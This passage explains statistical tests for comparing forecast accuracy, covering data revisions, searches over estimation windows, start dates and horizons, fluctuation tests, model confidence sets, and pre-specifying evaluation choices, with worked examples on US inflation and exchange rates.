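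In the extreme case, only the adjusted test has a false positive rate close to 5 percent. With realistic revisions, the conventional tests with special critical values are also fairly close, and the adjusted test is not clearly better. The main problem with revisions is that they reduce power. MSE-F detects a useful predictor 71 percent of the time without revisions and 27 percent with them, compared with 42 percent for the adjusted test with revisions. This advantage disappears as the sample grows, and with 160 forecasts MSE-F detects the predictor 70 percent of the time and the adjusted test 60 percent.

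The adjustment can also fail, because in some designs the variance it estimates is zero in large samples and the theory behind the test no longer applies. Adding a constant to the smaller model in the extreme case has this effect, and raises the adjusted test's false positive rate to 9–11 percent.

For non-nested models and exaggerated noise in the data revisions, the usual test gave false positives 11 to 12 percent of the time one quarter ahead, and the adjusted test 4 to 6 percent. With realistic noise, the two tests hardly differed at that horizon. Sample size mattered more. With 20 forecasts four quarters ahead, the usual test gave false positives 22 percent of the time, even when revisions were pure news and the test needed no correction for them. This suggests that researchers with few long-horizon forecasts should deal with the small-sample problem first.

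Clark and McCracken then forecast US inflation with real-time vintages from 1970 to 2003. They compared an autoregression with a larger model that adds GDP growth and two more lags of inflation. The table gives the results for forecasts one quarter ahead, with RMSFE ratios calculated from the reported mean squared errors. A statistic above 1.28 is significant at the 10 percent level in a one-sided test with normal critical values.

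| Actual | RMSFE ratio | Usual statistic | Adjusted statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate in the data set | 0.956 | 1.02 | 2.12 |
| One quarter later | 0.990 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Four quarters later | 0.983 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Twelve quarters later | 0.990 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Under the adjusted test, the gain is significant only against the first estimate. Under the usual test with normal critical values, it is not significant in any row, and under MSE-F with special critical values, it is significant in all four. A researcher could therefore defend either conclusion, that the gain is significant or that it is not, by choosing the test and the estimate used as the actual value after seeing the results.

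For forecasts one year ahead, the ratio is 0.86 against the first estimate, and the adjustment raises the statistic from 1.67 to 5.03. The gain is large, but a statistic of 5 probably overstates the certainty. It comes from a much smaller estimated standard error. The nested simulations cover only one-quarter forecasts, so they do not show whether that standard error is reliable when forecasts overlap.

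The adjustment has the opposite effect in a non-nested comparison between GDP growth and the output gap. For one-year forecasts from 1985 to 2003, the model with GDP growth has an RMSFE 16 percent lower than the model with the output gap when both are measured against the first estimate. Under the usual test, its advantage is significant at the 10 percent level against all four actuals, with statistics of 1.73 to 2.02 in absolute value. The adjustment lowers these statistics to between 1.11 and 1.19, and none is significant.

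### Matching the test to the comparison

Clark and McCracken's theory leaves out benchmark revisions, and their results for nested models cover only revisions that are noise. They suggest using the adjusted tests alongside conventional ones. With a rolling window of fixed length, the ordinary long-run variance of d includes the effects of both estimation error and revisions, as long as the revisions behave the same way throughout the sample. A rolling-window comparison of forecasts as used therefore needs no separate correction.

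| Models and question | Estimation window | Data | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys or other forecasts without estimated coefficients | None | Any with stable revisions | Diebold–Mariano with fixed-smoothing critical values |
| Any two models, accuracy as used | Rolling, fixed length | Any with stable revisions | Diebold–Mariano with fixed-smoothing critical values, plus a block test if errors are very skewed |
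| Non-nested, accuracy with true coefficients | Expanding | Unrevised, or revised only by news | Diebold–Mariano with fixed-smoothing critical values |
| Non-nested, accuracy with true coefficients | Expanding | Predictable revisions | Diebold–Mariano with and without the revision adjustment |
| Nested, whether extra predictors contain information | Expanding or long rolling | Unrevised | Clark–West, or MSE-F with special critical values |
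| Nested, accuracy as used | Expanding | Unrevised | Clark and McCracken's bootstrap |
| Nested, whether extra predictors contain information | Expanding | Predictable revisions | Revision-adjusted test alongside MSE-F |

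## Checking that a result does not depend on one window or period

The Diebold–Mariano test and similar tests are valid when the researcher chooses the comparison before seeing the results. A researcher who tries several windows, start dates and horizons and reports the best result is more likely to find a difference in forecast accuracy where none exists.

Suppose a researcher compares two equally accurate models with five independent tests at the 10 percent level. Each test has a 90 percent chance of showing no significant difference, so the chance that all five show none is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The chance that at least one shows a significant difference is therefore 41 percent. At the 5 percent level, it is 23 percent.

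Windows of similar length give similar forecasts, so the tests overlap. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore lower than it would be for independent tests, but still too high.

Two studies used simulations to measure how often searching for the best result produces a false positive. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, searched over window lengths in samples of 200 observations. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, searched over start dates for the evaluation sample. The table shows how often the best result looked significant at the 5 percent level when there was no true effect.

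| Search | False positives |
|---|---|
| Five independent tests | 23% |
| Five overlapping windows (Rossi and Inoue) | 13–15% |
| Every window from 30 to 170 observations (Rossi and Inoue) | 18–25% |
| Every start date, one extra predictor (Hansen and Timmermann) | 15% |
| Every start date, five extra predictors (Hansen and Timmermann) | 22% |

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests and an overall level of 10 percent, each test must be significant at 2 percent. The correction ignores the overlap, so it becomes too strict when there are many tests. Fosten and Gutknecht (2021) make this point in *Horizon confidence sets* for comparisons across many horizons. The methods below allow for the overlap.

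### Searching over window lengths

Rossi and Inoue turn the search itself into a test.

1. Set the shortest window at 15 percent of the sample and the longest at 85 percent. With 600 months of data, the range is 90 to 510 months.
2. Run the whole forecast comparison with every window length in the range, and calculate the Diebold–Mariano statistic each time.
3. Take either the largest absolute value or the average of the absolute values.
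4. For non-nested models, compare the largest with 2.75 or the average with 1.74 at the 5 percent level, instead of the usual 1.96.

Nested models need a different statistic and different critical values. With a rolling window and one extra predictor, the critical values are 5.21 for the largest value of the statistic and 1.72 for its average.

The next table shows the loss of power. In these simulations of 200 periods, one of two non-nested models has an advantage at first and then loses it. Each cell gives the share of samples in which the test found a difference.

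| Advantage lasts | One window of 40 | One window of 120 | Largest statistic | Average statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 periods | 16% | 4% | 8% | 3% |
| 120 periods | 52% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| 160 periods | 83% | 14% | 65% | 39% |

The largest statistic does worse than a well-chosen window but much better than a badly chosen one. The 120-observation window does badly partly because its first forecast comes after observation 120, when most or all of the advantage has gone.

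The test for non-nested models also finds a difference too rarely at long horizons. With 200 observations and equally accurate models, the largest statistic gave a false positive 0.4 percent of the time for forecasts four periods ahead, and never for forecasts eight periods ahead. The test would probably miss most real differences in twelve-month forecasts.

Rossi and Inoue applied the nested version to exchange rates. They compared a random walk with models that forecast from differences between countries in interest rates, or in inflation and output gaps. With a 120-month window, the results were significant at the 5 percent level for 4 of 17 combinations of country and model. Across all windows, the largest statistic was significant for 13 combinations and the average for 4. The gains tended to appear with short windows. For the interest rate model in Japan, the largest statistic was 10.4,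 but the average was −3.2. The predictors seem to have helped with some window lengths, but a forecaster would still have had to know which ones.

When the question is how accurate the forecasts are as used, the window is part of the forecasting method. For the previous section's series, with a true average of 0.05 and a noise variance of 1, a rolling average is exactly as accurate as a forecast of zero only if the window has 400 observations, because 1/400 equals 0.05². To test the accuracy of forecasts as used, Rossi and Inoue take the smallest absolute statistic over a range of windows and compare it with 1.96, so a result is significant only if the absolute statistic exceeds 1.96 at every window length in the range.

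### Searching over start dates

Hansen and Timmermann study nested models with an expanding window. The researcher reserves a share ρ of the sample for the first estimation and evaluates forecasts on the rest. Taking the largest MSE-F statistic over all values of ρ would be misleading because its critical value depends on ρ. With two extra predictors and a constant error variance, they show that the critical value for a test at level α (up to 50 percent) is

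2[ln ρ − √(1 − ρ) × ln(2α)].

The 5 percent critical value is 1.87 for ρ = 0.5, 1.25 for ρ = 0.9 and −0.24 for ρ = 0.1. It is negative for ρ = 0.1 because estimating two useless coefficients, starting from only a tenth of the data, should make the larger model clearly less accurate than the benchmark.

They therefore convert each statistic to a p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable to the larger model if the extra predictors are useless. They take the smallest p-value over all start dates between 10 and 90 percent of the way through the sample. With one extra predictor, this minimum must be below 1.3 percent to be significant at the 5 percent level, and below 2.9 percent at the 10 percent level.

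This protection makes it harder for a researcher who didn't search to show a significant result. A p-value of 3 percent from a start date chosen in advance is significant at the 5 percent level, but the same p-value isn't significant even at the 10 percent level if it is treated as the smallest from many start dates.

The risk of a false positive is greatest when the evaluation sample starts late. Even a search limited to start dates 80 to 90 percent of the way through the sample produces more than 10 percent false positives at the 5 percent level. Power is highest when the evaluation sample starts early, because it then contains more forecasts. A result that appears only in the last few years of a long sample therefore deserves extra suspicion.

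Hansen and Timmermann applied the test to monthly US inflation, comparing an autoregression with a model that adds four factors from 131 series. For evaluation samples starting in the mid-1970s, the p-values were close to one. They fell below 10 percent for start dates between 1980 and 1982, so a researcher who happened to begin in those years could have reported that the factors helped.

The paper gives the smallest p-value as 2.3 percent in one place and 1.8 percent in another. With four extra predictors, the adjusted cutoff for the 10 percent level is 2.0 percent, so only 1.8 percent is significant at that level. Neither value is significant at the 5 percent level. The printed 5 percent cutoff for three or more predictors, 0.1 percent, is probably a misprint. In the paper's simulations with four predictors, a cutoff of 1 percent gives 5.3 percent false positives, so the correct cutoff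 should be a little under 1 percent.

### Following relative accuracy through time

One model can forecast better than another for ten years and worse for the next ten, leaving an average difference in accuracy near zero. A plot of cumulative error differences shows such a switch, but a steep stretch may be due to chance. *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2007) proposed testing a measure of local accuracy. The version published in 2010 offers a fluctuation test and a one-time reversal test, which checks for a single lasting switch.

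1. Choose a number m of consecutive forecasts, such as half the evaluation sample.
2. Average the loss difference over the first m forecasts. Move forward one period and repeat to the end.
3. Multiply each average by √m and divide by the square root of the long-run variance.
4. Compare the largest absolute value with a critical value that allows for the search.

The eight loss differences in the previous section's example were 6, 9, 4, 1, −2, 1, 4 and 1, with a long-run variance of 20. With m = 4, the local averages are 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The first gives a statistic of 2 × 5/√20 = 2.24, compared with 1.90 for the whole sample. This exceeds 1.96, but that critical value is for a single statistic, and 2.24 is the largest of five. The 5 percent critical value for the largest statistic is about 2.8 when m is half the sample, so the result is not significant.

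The test is poor at detecting a small but steady advantage. An advantage that would give a statistic of about 2.5 over the whole sample gives only about 1.8 over half of it, and the critical value is higher. The researcher also has to choose m, which is one more setting to search over. Krueger's *Fluctuation Test* documents an R function that accepts values of m from 10 to 90 percent of the evaluation sample.

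Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, point out that the tests can lose power when the shift in relative accuracy is largest, because a large shift inflates a variance estimate that allows for correlation over time. They suggest testing directly for a structural break in the average loss difference.

The ordinary Diebold–Mariano test has a similar problem. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that if relative accuracy varies over time, the test almost never gives a false positive in large samples but can miss real differences in average accuracy. An insignificant result over thirty unstable years is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally accurate on average.

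A significant fluctuation in forecasting performance does not show that a model's coefficients changed. Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, points out that performance can vary over time without breaks in the coefficients, and that such breaks do not always make it vary.

### Testing several horizons together

Results can change erratically from one forecast horizon to the next. *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* (Quaedvlieg, 2019) compares direct forecasts with iterated ones, which apply a one-month model repeatedly. It uses 170 monthly US series and a 120-month rolling window. With four lags, the iterated forecasts were significantly better for almost half of the series at 19 months, but for only about 30 percent at 20 months.

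Quaedvlieg proposes two joint tests. The average test applies the Diebold–Mariano test to the loss difference averaged over all horizons. The uniform test checks whether one method is better at every horizon, using the smallest of the single-horizon statistics. Both get their critical values from a moving-block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of consecutive periods to preserve correlation over time. Neither test covers models estimated on an expanding window.

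On the average test, iterated forecasts were significantly better for 50 to 70 percent of the series. Pooling the horizons often increases power, but a large gain at some horizons can hide a loss at others. The result also depends on the weight given to each horizon.

Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023) prove in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited* that the uniform test's critical values are wrong. The bootstrap behind those values assumes that the methods are equally accurate at every horizon. But the claim being tested, that one method is better at every horizon, is also false if that method is much better at most horizons and only equal at one.

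If the statistics at two horizons are independent and the methods are equal at both, the smaller statistic exceeds 0.76 5 percent of the time, because each exceeds it with probability 0.224 and 0.224² is 0.05. If one method is far better at the first horizon and equal at the second, the smaller statistic is almost always the second one, which exceeds 0.76 by chance 22 percent of the time. With five horizons, the same reasoning gives a critical value of −0.12 and a false positive rate of 55 percent. Correlation between horizons reduces the problem but does not remove it.

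The correct critical value at the 5 percent level is 1.645, so the method has to be significantly better at each horizon individually. Monschang and colleagues reran the test on four of Quaedvlieg's series. Two remained significant, and only when the test covered the two-month horizon alone. The R package forecastdom still offers the bootstrap version of the uniform test, so its users should compare the statistic with 1.645 themselves.

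The corrected test has much less power. If a method has an 80 percent chance of a significant result at each of five independent horizons, its chance of significant results at all five is only 33 percent.

### Comparing many models

Comparing twenty models two at a time means testing 190 pairs. The model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, does not require choosing a single best model. Quaedvlieg describes the steps of the procedure.

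1. Start with all the models.
2. Test whether they are all equally accurate. The statistic is the largest of the pairwise Diebold–Mariano statistics, with a critical value from a bootstrap.
3. If the test rejects equality, remove the worst model and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when the test no longer rejects. The remaining models form the set.

At the 10 percent level, the model confidence set contains the best model at least 90 percent of the time in large samples. Hansen and colleagues applied the method to Stock and Watson's inflation forecasts, among other problems. With few forecasts, the set can include nearly every model because the data cannot distinguish between them. The method also accounts only for the models the researcher enters, so it does not correct for the earlier selection if the researcher tried forty models and entered the best ten.

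### Fixing the choices in advance

A researcher who chooses the estimation window in advance does not need to correct for searching over windows. A statistic of 2.3 is then significant at the 5 percent level. It would not be significant if it were the largest statistic over all windows, because the critical value for that maximum is 2.75. Choosing the window in advance therefore avoids the loss of power that comes with the correction.

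The plan should name the window, the vintage rule (for example, the FRED-MD file for each month), the data release used as the actual value, the horizons, the evaluation periods and the main test. The study of Federal Reserve minutes and US growth fixed its design this way. But a plan cannot undo an earlier search by other people. Hansen and Timmermann warn that even if each researcher uses a single start date, the profession may have tried many, and this experience can influence which date looks natural.

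### Reading a grid of results

Even with a plan, readers will want to know whether another window would have changed the result. The researcher can show them a table of results for every combination of window, horizon and period tried, with the planned combination marked. The invented example below gives the ratio of a model's RMSFE to that of an AR(1) estimated on the same window.

| Window | 1 month, 1995–2007 | 1 month, 2008–2019 | 12 months, 1995–2007 | 12 months, 2008–2019 |
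|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 months | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 | **0.92** |
| 240 months | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Expanding | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The model wins in one cell of twelve. A Diebold–Mariano statistic of 2.1 in that cell would be significant on its own. But if the cells were independent and the models equally accurate, at least one of the twelve statistics would reach 2.1 in absolute value 35 percent of the time. The Bonferroni critical value for twelve tests is 2.87, which is too strict because the cells overlap. However, 2.1 is also below Rossi and Inoue's critical value of 2.75, which corrects only for the search over windows. None of the methods above corrects for searching over windows, horizons and periods together.

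The ratio may also be low because the benchmark did badly. Suppose the AR(1)'s RMSFE in the last column is 2.20 with 120 months of data, 2.05 with 240 and 2.00 with an expanding window. The model's RMSFE is then 2.02, 2.09 and 2.06. The short window lowers the model's RMSFE slightly but raises the AR(1)'s by much more, and the AR(1) with an expanding window would have done slightly better than the model at its best.

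The researcher may conclude that, from 2008 to 2019, the model's twelve-month forecasts had a lower RMSFE than those of an AR(1) estimated on the same 120-month windows, but not that the model forecasts better in general. The grid also does not prove the model useless, since a real advantage could be limited to long horizons after a structural break. If so, windows of 100 or 150 months and horizons of 9 or 15 months should show some of the same gain. The stronger check is to choose this window and horizon now and test the model on forecasts for later years.

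Publishing the forecasts lets readers make some of these checks. If each row gives the forecast origin, target month, forecast and actual value, they can change the evaluation period, score the forecasts against another release or check whether a single month produced the gain. To change the estimation window or the data vintage, they also need the code and the archived files. Monschang and colleagues used the data, code and critical values that Quaedvlieg posted online to show how much the correction changed the published results.
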